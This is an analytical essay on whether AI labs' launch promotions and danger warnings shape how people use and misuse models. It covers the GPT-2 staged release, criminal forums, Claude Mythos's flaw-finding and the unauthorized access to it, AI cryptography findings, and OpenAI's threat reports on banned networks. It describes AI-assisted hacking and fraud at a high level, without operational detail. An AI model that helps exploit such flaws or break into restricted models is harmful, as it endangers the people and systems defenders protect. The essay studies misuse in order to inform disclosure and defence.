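Business Standard's *'India is now our fastest-growing market', says OpenAI COO on ChatGPT boom* reported OpenAI's figure that 130 million people made more than 700 million images in the first week, or about five each. *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025) gave OpenAI's figure for new users that week as 100 million. Outside data suggest a much smaller change. Reuters (2025) cited an estimate by the research firm Similarweb that ChatGPT had just passed 150 million weekly active users, and The Jerusalem Post described this as a rise of 5% on the week before, or about 7 million people.

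The estimates presumably count different things. Similarweb doesn't have access to OpenAI's own records, and someone who signs up to make one picture counts as a new account but may not become a regular user. Still, an analyst estimating how much the launch increased use could get an answer 14 times larger from one source than from another.

These numbers don't isolate Altman's influence. The generator was new, so there is no earlier usage to compare them with. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week* also notes that free users now had limited access, which would have increased sign-ups whatever Altman posted. According to Orosz, demand far exceeded what OpenAI had prepared for. The company would presumably have prepared for a trend it had planned, so the users who shared their pictures probably did more than Altman to start it.

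Altman may still have influenced what people thought was acceptable. According to OpenAI's technical report, the image generator would refuse to imitate the style of a living artist, but Fortune (2025) pointed out that users could imitate Studio Ghibli, whose co-founder Hayao Miyazaki is still working. Far more people must have seen Altman's profile picture than read the report, and a user who wondered whether OpenAI minded would have concluded from the picture that it didn't.

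Whether the Ghibli trend was misuse is debatable. OpenAI's safeguards allowed it, but the company was still fighting several copyright lawsuits. Steering is easier to test here because requests name the style, so OpenAI could count how often people asked for Ghibli each hour and compare this with requests for other well-known animation styles. The new generator and free access should have raised requests for all these styles, so a jump in Ghibli requests alone after Altman changed his profile picture would be evidence that he contributed, provided no other popular post appeared in the same hour.

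### Medical scans and health questions

Musk's public request for medical scans in October 2024 is easier to link to people's behavior than the other cases, because those who posted scans in response almost certainly did so partly because of the request. It is hard to know how many people responded this way.

If one in 10,000 of the post's 41 million views led to an upload, Grok would have received about 4,100 scans; at one in 1,000, it would have received 41,000. Either number is enough to fill the replies and give journalists plenty of examples, so the public reaction would look much the same. Many uploads would also stay private, because a patient can show Grok a scan without telling anyone on X.

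OpenAI promotes health uses and reports that 40 million people seek health information. That use existed before ChatGPT Health, so the launch can't have caused it.

Those 40 million people were already asking ChatGPT medical questions, but a launch post could have persuaded them to connect their medical records, which was new and riskier for their privacy. The most useful figure would be the share of existing health users who connected their records, split by whether they had seen the announcement or just found the option in the app. Neither OpenAI nor xAI appears to have released data this specific.

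### Promoted uses that fell short

All these cases came to public attention because many people seemed to do what a company had promoted. Suppose companies promote 50 uses of AI in a year, and one in ten would have surged for unrelated reasons. Even if promotion had no effect, five of them would surge after being promoted, and journalists would write about those five and ignore the other 45.

Failures are harder to document because companies seldom publish figures for features that few people want. Perplexity's Comet is a partial example. The company presents it as an assistant that can book flights and make purchases as well as edit documents and send emails. But EMARKETER, a market research firm, concluded from Perplexity's data that people mostly wanted help with productivity and did not treat Comet as a "digital concierge".

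Shopping made up 10% of agent requests, and much of that was browsing. Yang and colleagues found that 6.4% of all requests involved searching for products and 5.2% involved summarising product information. Buying something was not among the ten most common tasks, so it appeared in at most about 3.3% of requests. Travel made up a larger share of people's first requests to the agent than of their requests overall. It was also the category people were least likely to stay in for their next request.

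Need seems to explain much of the difference between how often people use Comet for travel and for coursework. Most people travel a few times a year, while students have coursework every week, and advertisements can do little to change how often someone needs a flight. Among users who worked in hospitality and tourism, travel accounted for 35% of requests, compared with 6% among software workers. Need is a simpler explanation than the alternative, which is that promotion got people to try Comet for travel but the results weren't good enough to bring them back. If the alternative were true, it would contrast with the experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which one conversation with an AI made people more willing to have another.

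Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed how companies marketed 102 AI agents, then asked 31 people to try representative examples of the advertised uses with two popular agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed but ran into serious difficulties, partly because the agents' abilities did not match their expectations. Marketing can thus get people to try something without leading to much lasting use. Similarly, if a company advertises a browser that takes quizzes and the browser fails most of them, attempts to cheat may rise a lot while the number of students who benefit hardly changes.

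### Grading the cases

A case is better evidence of steering if use changed soon after the message, similar people who missed the message didn't change their use, the message could plausibly have caused the change, and there were few other possible causes. The cases are strongest on the third test, mechanism, which is also the easiest to pass because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any successful promotion afterwards.

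| Case | Timing | Comparison group | Mechanism | Main rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's advertisements | Weak: they came within days of the worldwide release | Possible, none published | Strong: permission | Free access, new term, referral payments |
| Google's label | Strong: it appeared and disappeared | Possible, none published | Strong: a visible cue during quizzes | New term, press coverage, easier access |
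| Altman and Ghibli | Fair: posts and use rose together | None | Strong: an easily copied example | New tool, free access, users' own posts |
| Musk and medical scans | Fair: replies followed the post | None | Strong: a direct request | People who would have used another chatbot |
| ChatGPT Health | Weak: the known figure predates the launch | None | Fair: an assurance about records | New feature, existing demand |
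| Comet for travel and shopping | Weak: no date for the promotion | Other uses of Comet | Fair: awareness | Infrequent need, disappointing results |

The Ghibli trend has the largest published numbers, but they offer almost no way to separate the effect of the message from that of the product. Google's label is the best case for separating the two, but it has no published numbers. Google could fill this gap by publishing a chart of how often students on course sites opened Lens each day, by any route, from August to October 2025. If use hardly changed on 2 September, the teachers who feared the label were mostly wrong about its effect, and a company's wording on a button would matter less than its decision to put the tool in the browser.

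## What happened after labs warned that a model was dangerous

Labs sometimes publicise a capability because they think it is dangerous. A warning draws would-be attackers' attention to the capability, much as an advertisement would (an "attention hazard"), but it can also give defenders time to prepare. OpenAI had to weigh these effects in 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full model.

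### GPT-2 and the anonymous forums

In February 2019, OpenAI released the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It withheld the others because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released a larger version in May, another in August and the largest in November.

Many academics thought that OpenAI was only seeking publicity. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the techniques behind such models, took the danger more seriously. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), he argued that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved at all. If so, rivals learned the most useful fact from the announcement, even though OpenAI withheld the model. He estimated that another organisation would need about $100,000 and at least a couple of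 months to copy GPT-2. Students at two universities replicated it before OpenAI's final release. One student decided not to publish his version, while another group published a similar model, partly to show that this was feasible.

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that people on these sites discussed misusing GPT-2, but that the company found no direct misuse. It saw no clear sharing of malicious code and only a few explicit plans, and the people involved showed little understanding of machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention had prompted the discussion, which had declined by the time of the May release.

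OpenAI kept monitoring such groups, including some that discussed malware and computer fraud. By the time it described GPT-3 in 2020, it had seen fewer experiments with misuse and no successful deployments. Discussion of misuse had correlated with media coverage of language models.

Talk about GPT-2 had faded before OpenAI released the second version, which suggests that the warning and the press coverage had drawn people's attention. If people had been talking about the model because they could use it, talk should have grown as larger versions came out. But OpenAI published no counts, so outsiders can't tell how large the initial rise was. The company also had an interest in finding little misuse, because this justified releasing the rest of the model.

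The absence of misuse is weaker evidence that warnings are harmless, because GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from it without a person checking them. Security analysts OpenAI consulted before releasing GPT-3 had seen no convincing demonstration that language models were much better than existing ways of producing text. The GPT-2 result would not apply to a tool that unskilled people can use successfully, such as Grok's image editor.

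Forum monitoring also misses the most capable groups. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that state-sponsored hackers and similar groups are hard to observe. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. OpenAI's evidence therefore covers amateurs and moderately skilled people who discuss their plans in public.

### Talk about AI on criminal forums

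In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large dark web forum, for 32 AI-related terms. The posts and comments date from February 2018 to January 2026. The researchers studied the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which was a launch and not a warning, but it shows how publicity affects talk in these groups.

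| Subject of the community | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after | Share of all posts and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools | 14 | 668 | 1.04% |
| Stolen card data | 6 | 90 | 0.09% |
| Fraud techniques | 58 | 228 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 5 | 25 | 0.18% |
| Attacks on banks | 0 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Money laundering | 0 | 5 | 0.04% |

Mentions of AI rose from 1.4 to 29.1 a month, a 20-fold increase. Some of this increase was inevitable because people could not mention ChatGPT before its release. Excluding all 375 matches for its name still leaves at least 18 mentions a month, about 13 times the earlier rate. Activity on the nine communities also ranged from roughly 250 to 7,500 posts and comments a month, and busier forums contain more mentions of almost any topic.

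Despite the increase, AI appeared in only 0.30% of posts and comments. Most of the discussion of AI was in the hacking community, and people discussing bank attacks or money laundering hardly mentioned it. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that criminals who share knowledge adopted AI long before those who carry out the frauds. That is plausible, but the figures measure how much people discuss AI better than how much they use it, because a fraudster can write a hundred emails with a chatbot without mentioning it on a forum.

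Replies to these posts suggest that interest wears off. In the hacking community, where AI had become an ordinary subject, posts about it got no more comments than other posts. In the communities that trade stolen card data, where AI was still a rare subject, posts about it had a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. Sundriyal and colleagues interpret the difference as a response to novelty.

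Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked more directly at whether talk about AI led people to use it. They drew on a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million messages from cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found substantial interest in AI but little disruption of cybercrime. Unskilled people got less from AI coding tools than from ready-made scripts, and those who did benefit from the tools were mostly skilled already. AI had its largest effects on work that criminals had already automated, such as running social media bots. Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging evidence that labs' safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm.

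These findings suggest that most of these people held back because older methods were cheaper or worked better, not because they hadn't heard of AI. Many had presumably tried it. *AI in the underground*, from the security company Sophos, describes similar scepticism among criminals, along with many unvalidated claims about AI-built tools.

Hughes and colleagues mention another study that found that reports of abusive internet addresses and cryptocurrency scams increased after ChatGPT came out. A simple before-and-after comparison can't show whether ChatGPT caused the increase, let alone whether publicity about it did.

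Both forum studies also use data from before April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Criminals who ignored a mediocre coding assistant may respond differently to a warning about a model like that.

### The al-Qaeda memo

Dangerous groups rarely leave a record of where they got an idea, but one was found on two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul. The seller said they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. According to an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, the computers contained a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of the group's leaders, sent to Atif on 15 April 1999.

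Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of biological and chemical weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that they were easy to make. Al-Qaeda started a programme the following month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The article suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, then the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

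The memo is unusually good evidence of motive because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague. But he was also recommending the project, and the enemy's fear of the weapons strengthened his case for acquiring them, so he may have exaggerated the role of the warnings.

Other evidence in the same article points to an earlier interest. When al-Qaeda's leaders formalised their organisation in the early 1990s, it included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced the group's interest to 1995, when the Aum Shinrikyo cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. These accounts are compatible if al-Qaeda already wanted a weapon that could kill large numbers of people and American warnings helped it choose one. That is a narrower claim than Lewis and colleagues' claim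 that American concern prompted the programme.

The programme failed. Its first scientist could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. The group abandoned his successor's laboratory when American-led forces entered Afghanistan in October 2001. Al-Zawahiri had believed the enemy's claim that such weapons were simple to make, but they were not, at least for him. A warning that exaggerates how easy something is may therefore cause more attempts than successes, so counting attempts would overstate the harm it did.

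A single document also can't show how often warnings have this effect. Historians know about the memo because a reporter happened to buy the computers that held it. Nobody knows how many armed groups heard the same warnings and did nothing, or how many acted on them and left no record. The memo doesn't show what Americans gained from the warnings either, such as better preparation for an attack. It proves that a public warning can influence a dangerous group's choice of weapon, which is reason enough to word warnings carefully, but it doesn't settle whether officials should have kept quiet.

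### Warnings that defenders can act on

Defenders can act on a warning about a software flaw more easily than one about a germ, because they can often install a fix. But attackers read the same warning, so the outcome depends on whether defenders fix the flaw before attackers exploit it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers already know about a flaw and use it to break into 10 computers a week. If the researcher who found it says nothing, this continues for 50 weeks, until somebody else reveals it. If the researcher announces it immediately, more attackers learn of it and the rate jumps to 100 a week, then falls as people install the fix. If the rate falls steadily, the total number of break-ins is approximately:

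total = initial weekly rate × weeks for the rate to halve ÷ 0.69

| Situation (invented figures) | Initial weekly rate | Time to halve | Total break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10 | No fall for 50 weeks | 500 |
| Announcement, fast repair | 100 | 2 weeks | 290 |
| Announcement, slow repair | 100 | 4 weeks | 580 |
| Announcement, fast repair, better-equipped attackers | 200 | 2 weeks | 580 |

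The announcement increases attacks tenfold at first in both the second and third rows, but reduces total attacks when people install the fix quickly. An analyst who looked only at the first week would conclude that announcing the flaw was a mistake. If no attacker knew about the flaw beforehand, staying silent would do no harm until one found it, and the case for waiting would be much stronger.

The last row shows how AI could change the result. Fortune (2026) reported that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. If attackers use AI to exploit an announcement on a larger scale, defenders have to install fixes faster to keep the total from rising.

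Security researchers usually tell a program's makers about a flaw and give them time to fix it before publishing the details. Howard compared this practice with the choice OpenAI faced over GPT-2. He was wary of a norm that would let AI developers release such tools without warning, but he said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model. A company can't patch a capability the way it patches a program. The closest equivalent is to give defenders the model first, so they can find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

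### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Instead, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

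Anthropic publicised the capability but withheld most of the details. It described three flaws that the makers of the affected software had already fixed. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now. A reader with bad intentions would have learned that AI was very good at finding flaws, but not where most of those flaws were.

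Defenders gained a lot from the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported two weeks later that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used it to find and fix 271 flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations. The number of repaired computers may lag well behind, because developers have to fix the flaws and users have to install the fixes.

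Most of this benefit came from access to the model, which Anthropic could have arranged without telling the public. However, the secret was unlikely to last. Fortune had already revealed the model's existence after Anthropic left details of it in a publicly accessible database. Thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, according to David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. If Anthropic had not announced the model, leaks and rumours would probably have alerted attackers without giving defenders much help.

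Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was located. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems.

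This was misuse because it broke Anthropic's rules, but the group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. Fortune described its members as "info-seekers". The timing suggests that the announcement prompted the break-in, or at least that the group learned from it that the model could now be found. But because they succeeded on the first day, they had probably been looking for some time, and the earlier leak had already given them a reason to look. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, the same people would have had it anyway, along with others who wanted to use it for attacks.

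Criminals also exploited the publicity without using the model. *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026), by BforeAI, a company that sells protection against phishing, described newly registered websites that used the Mythos name, including one that posed as an advanced security platform from Anthropic. As a restricted product becomes more famous, more people want it and it becomes easier to cheat them with an imitation. Monitoring the real model would not detect this kind of harm.

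Journalists then carried the warning to people who would not have read a post about software security. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport quotes the columnist Thomas Friedman, who wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack major infrastructure. Friedman's message was more alarming than Anthropic's and more useful to someone looking for a way to do harm.

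Warnings can also serve a lab's commercial interests. Sam Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Critics had said something similar about OpenAI and GPT-2. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful features at first. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and Mozilla's 271 fixes were real, but it gives a lab a reason to publicise the danger far beyond the people who can do something about it.

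No one appears to have published figures on how criminals' talk or behaviour changed after 7 April. An analyst could start with the Cambridge researchers' collection and count daily mentions of Mythos and of AI hacking in general, then check whether the people posting had shown any interest before and whether they went on to share working tools. The first few weeks would be the most informative, because other warnings soon followed. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies said in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). By then, anyone who followed the news had heard the message several times, so another warning probably taught them little.

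### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which described two improved attacks that researchers had found with Mythos. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company was more careful in November with new results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It first shared the results privately with several cryptographers.

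*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (Knodel, 2026) describes how experts set up a website for a new group that would give measured advice on findings about encryption. People took the group's existence as a sign of catastrophe, and rumours spread before the cryptographers could report. When Anthropic published the results on 30 November, the group found no practical break of any standard in use. Knodel concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting to communicate. But the website had promised a statement without giving one, which left people to guess.

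The people who suspected something serious were partly right, though about different findings. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's codebreaking and communications security agency, urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public and unrelated to the lattice results.

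The labs said what defenders should do without revealing how an attack would work. They advised people to adopt the new standards, which rely on different mathematics, and promised to move their own systems to them in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. They withheld their methods and the exact timelines of their discoveries, presumably because a rival who knew how long the work took could estimate how hard it would be to repeat. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

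This warning creates a different risk from the one about al-Qaeda. Governments that spy on encrypted messages already know that breaking encryption would be useful, but they may not have known that current AI can make progress on it. By Howard's reasoning, that information is valuable even without the method, and it is most valuable to skilled groups with money and computers. An unskilled criminal can do almost nothing with it. The usual argument that determined actors learn little from a public warning is weaker here, because they learn from this one that a search they had already considered is likely to succeed.

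Defenders, however, can't prepare in secret, because moving the internet to new encryption involves a huge number of companies and public bodies. Their managers need a reason to spend money on it sooner, and the labs could not have given them that reason without also informing foreign governments. Saying nothing would have kept the weaknesses secret only until another lab found them.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, supported careful disclosure of findings that threaten systems in use, especially when people need time to respond, but opposed slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers trust a system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also doubted that anyone could confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded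 a company that sells encryption products, and the labs that cited her in their statement also have an interest in continuing their work.

Her distinction works only if labs can keep their findings secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause the work, and that some intelligence officials feared China could steal it. This fear seems reasonable, since outsiders got into Mythos on its first day. On 7 December, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cited Reuters as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused.

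Whether the pause is wise depends on how a foreign government would most likely get the results. A pause reduces what there is to steal, which matters if the government would have to steal them. If it could find them with its own models, a pause mainly delays defenders, as Goldwasser argued. The labs' statement supports her side to some extent, because Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third lab with a strong enough model could do the same.

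The public messages also caused harm unrelated to any attack. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets before the labs and the government coordinated their statements. It will be hard to establish whether the warnings did more good than harm. Researchers can compare how many websites and companies adopt the new encryption over the next year with the earlier trend, but they may have to wait much longer to learn what foreign intelligence agencies did after reading the same statement.

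## Usage records, threat reports and the forecasting of misuse

Labs know far more than outsiders about what people do after a launch or a warning because they have records of users' requests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish summaries of ordinary use, and OpenAI also reports on malicious users it has banned. The companies didn't design these publications to measure how their communications affect use, but a forecast of misuse has to start from records like these.

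### What people ask for

OpenAI's Signals dataset covers 1 million ChatGPT messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026, all from adults. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews all 24 files of the October release. A language model gives each message one of 23 labels, using the same written instructions as Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study, and OpenAI groups the labels into seven topics.

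| Type of message | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that people now look things up about as often as they ask for help with writing. Over the period covered, the share of messages from people with typically feminine first names rose from 42.2% to 51.8%, while the share from 18- to 24-year-olds fell from 39.3% to 30.6%. The mix of topics could therefore have shifted because the users changed, even if nobody changed their habits.

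For the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February and found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of those on its chatbot. Since November, coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations and personal use had risen from 35% to 42%. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, and the most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reported on a narrower study in November of scientific research, in which data analysis accounted for 33.7% of 207,049 sessions. However, the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

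Outside researchers have one large record of their own, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*. For this study, 73,852 Americans agreed to share a year of ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026. Health was the most common of 28 subjects, accounting for one conversation in ten. OpenAI's seven topics don't show this because they group health questions with tutoring and how-to advice under practical guidance. The choice of categories therefore partly determines which uses look important.

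### Comparing use with promotion

Images are the clearest match between what OpenAI promoted and what people did. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) argues that new capabilities draw attention to particular uses and drive adoption. Its example is multimedia, which reached 7.8% of messages after the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. But it also says that multimedia use had already been climbing that year before the launch. Chatterji and colleagues put the share at just over 7% in mid-2025, after the Studio Ghibli trend. If the figures are comparable, Images 2.0 added little to the share. They may not be, since Southern found a smaller rise in information-seeking in the new data than in earlier figures.

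Work shows the clearest mismatch between promotion and use. OpenAI has promoted ChatGPT heavily as a tool for work, yet the work-related share of messages fell by more than a third. The promotion may still have worked. Total traffic had to grow by only 60% for the number of work messages to stay the same, and it probably grew by more. Many of the most enthusiastic work users may also have moved to company accounts or the coding agent Codex, which OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes. If a campaign persuaded every programmer to switch to Codex, programming messages in this dataset would fall sharply.

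Even if usage perfectly matched what a lab promoted, the lab could have been following its users, as OpenAI seems to have done when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. The order of events is more informative. Rutgers publishes each subject's weekly share of conversations, so anyone can check whether health questions rose after the launch, although New Year's health resolutions could also explain a rise.

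Deadlines and school terms can cause larger jumps in usage than most launches. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, tax questions to Claude were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April. If a lab had published a demonstration of tax preparation on 10 April, a simple count of tax questions would have made it look very successful. In the Rutgers data, schoolwork climbs in late August, just before Google added its homework label, and falls by half over the winter break.

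A change in one use's share also changes the shares of the others. Between November and February, personal use of Claude rose by seven points. The fall in coursework alone would have raised it from 35% to 38%, which accounts for three of those points. Anthropic attributes part of the change to casual users who signed up from about February. However, 44% of the newest users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. That gap is too small for new users to easily explain the other four points, so longer-standing users probably changed their behaviour as well. The records don't show why, though Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at the same time as it took the sample.

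Launches may affect which chatbot people use more than what they do with it. Almost all the tasks that Anthropic found in February had already appeared in its earlier samples, even though it had released two models since the autumn. But its list of tasks comes from a government database of existing occupations, so it would miss new uses that aren't part of any job. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. They may be discovering these uses through practice, but people who have had accounts for longer have also seen more announcements.

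None of these studies measures misuse. OpenAI sorts messages by subject, not by whether they break its rules. It could add a misuse category to the same monthly sample. If one message in 10,000 were abusive, the sample would contain about 100 abusive messages, enough to notice a doubling. But if the classifier also flagged one innocent message in 1,000, it would flag about 1,100 messages in a normal month and 1,200 after the doubling. A small change to the classifier could cause the same increase.

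Anthropic acknowledged in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that outsiders depend on the labs' choices, writing that labs' analyses "often answer the lab's questions" and not the researchers'. It let three outside groups design their own studies of Claude's usage data, which it believes was a first for public, independent research on an AI company's records. This arrangement would suit a study of what users did before and after a launch.

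### How banned users came to their methods

OpenAI has published reports on malicious users since February 2024. By October 2025, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, it had banned and described more than 40 networks. It concluded that these networks were repeatedly adding AI to their existing methods rather than inventing new ones. A Chinese-language group, for example, used ChatGPT to draft deceptive emails and correct its code. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new abilities or led them to new tactics.

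The cases from 2026 mostly fit this description. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes romance scams and fake law firms that promised to recover victims' lost money. Criminals ran both kinds of fraud before they had chatbots. In August, OpenAI banned a network in the Cambodian town of Poipet that had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams (TechRadar, *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*). The same month, it banned Russian accounts that promoted a think tank; people the think tank presented as its researchers said it had falsely claimed them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*).

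The latest report, from October 2026, describes an even more ordinary use. Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT chiefly to write internal reports for an unknown superior (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026). Much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). A launch post probably didn't give anyone the idea for this operation.

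Some of these groups depend little on any particular tool, and in two cases misuse appears to have moved elsewhere after OpenAI blocked it. In one of the February cases, a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that colleagues had carried out the campaign without it. OpenAI also linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to a group that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

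The view that most malicious users add AI to their existing work is a good fit for the networks OpenAI describes. It suggests that labs' messages have little effect on which crimes such groups choose, but we can infer much less from it about how they choose their tools. A fraud ring that has always needed translators could learn from a launch post that a new model writes convincing Indonesian, and OpenAI would still record this as AI in an existing workflow. The reports rarely explain how a group learned that a model could help.

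One exception was a Cambodian romance scam in which an automated chatbot posed as a dating agency's receptionist before handing victims over to human staff, a setup OpenAI called unusual. Another was the Chinese-language group, which was exploring whether it could automate more of its work with DeepSeek, another company's model. Such groups evidently look for new uses of AI, and publicity is one way to find them.

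Public discussion of AI reaches criminals. After people online had spent months treating the long dash as a sign of AI writing, one scam network either asked ChatGPT to leave the dashes out or removed them by hand. OpenAI inferred that the network knew about the discussion. That discussion didn't come from a lab, and it changed how the network hid its methods but not what it did to victims. Still, people who follow talk about punctuation have probably also heard about major launches, and they may read OpenAI's threat reports, which describe other groups' methods.

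The bigger weakness of this evidence is that it includes almost nothing about casual misuse. OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour across accounts, because a single request to translate a text or build a website may be innocent. This is a sensible way to find organised groups, but it will usually miss a teenager who alters one classmate's photograph. The reports are therefore strong evidence only about determined groups, whom labs' public messages probably affect least.

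OpenAI also chooses which cases to describe, and a finding that its models give criminals nothing new reflects well on the company. Hughes and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion from criminal forums, which supports the finding, at least for the models of that period. Some of the company's omissions are harder to justify. In October 2025 it estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. It published only this ratio, though it must have had some estimate of both numbers. A monthly count of scam attempts would be far more useful for judging the effect of a launch. OpenAI could also publish the date when each banned network first tried each method, so that researchers could compare those dates with its announcements.

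### What OpenAI expected from GPT-3

Labs prepare for the misuse they expect, and their expectations can be wrong. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. It wrote in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it had first aimed its rules and detection systems at misleading political content and, for its coding model, at malware. It went on to stop hundreds of actors with a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products through spam and acting out racist fantasies.

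OpenAI had been studying political influence operations since 2018 and had given fake news as a reason for withholding GPT-2. Earlier campaigns had relied on people who wrote long articles by hand, so OpenAI assumed propagandists would want long articles from GPT-3 and limited how much text it could produce at once. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking. The company came to believe that short posts might be the greater danger because they could make misleading content look popular.

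These findings also suggest that money and personal taste can influence how people misuse models more than what a lab says about possible uses. By 2022, OpenAI and the press had been warning for three years that language models could produce political disinformation. If those warnings had strongly influenced which misuse people tried, OpenAI should have found far more disinformation than any other misuse, particularly since it was looking for it. Instead, many users wanted to sell things. This isn't a clean test, because OpenAI's defences may have deterred some propagandists and the company approved users from a waiting list.

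### The PPOu framework

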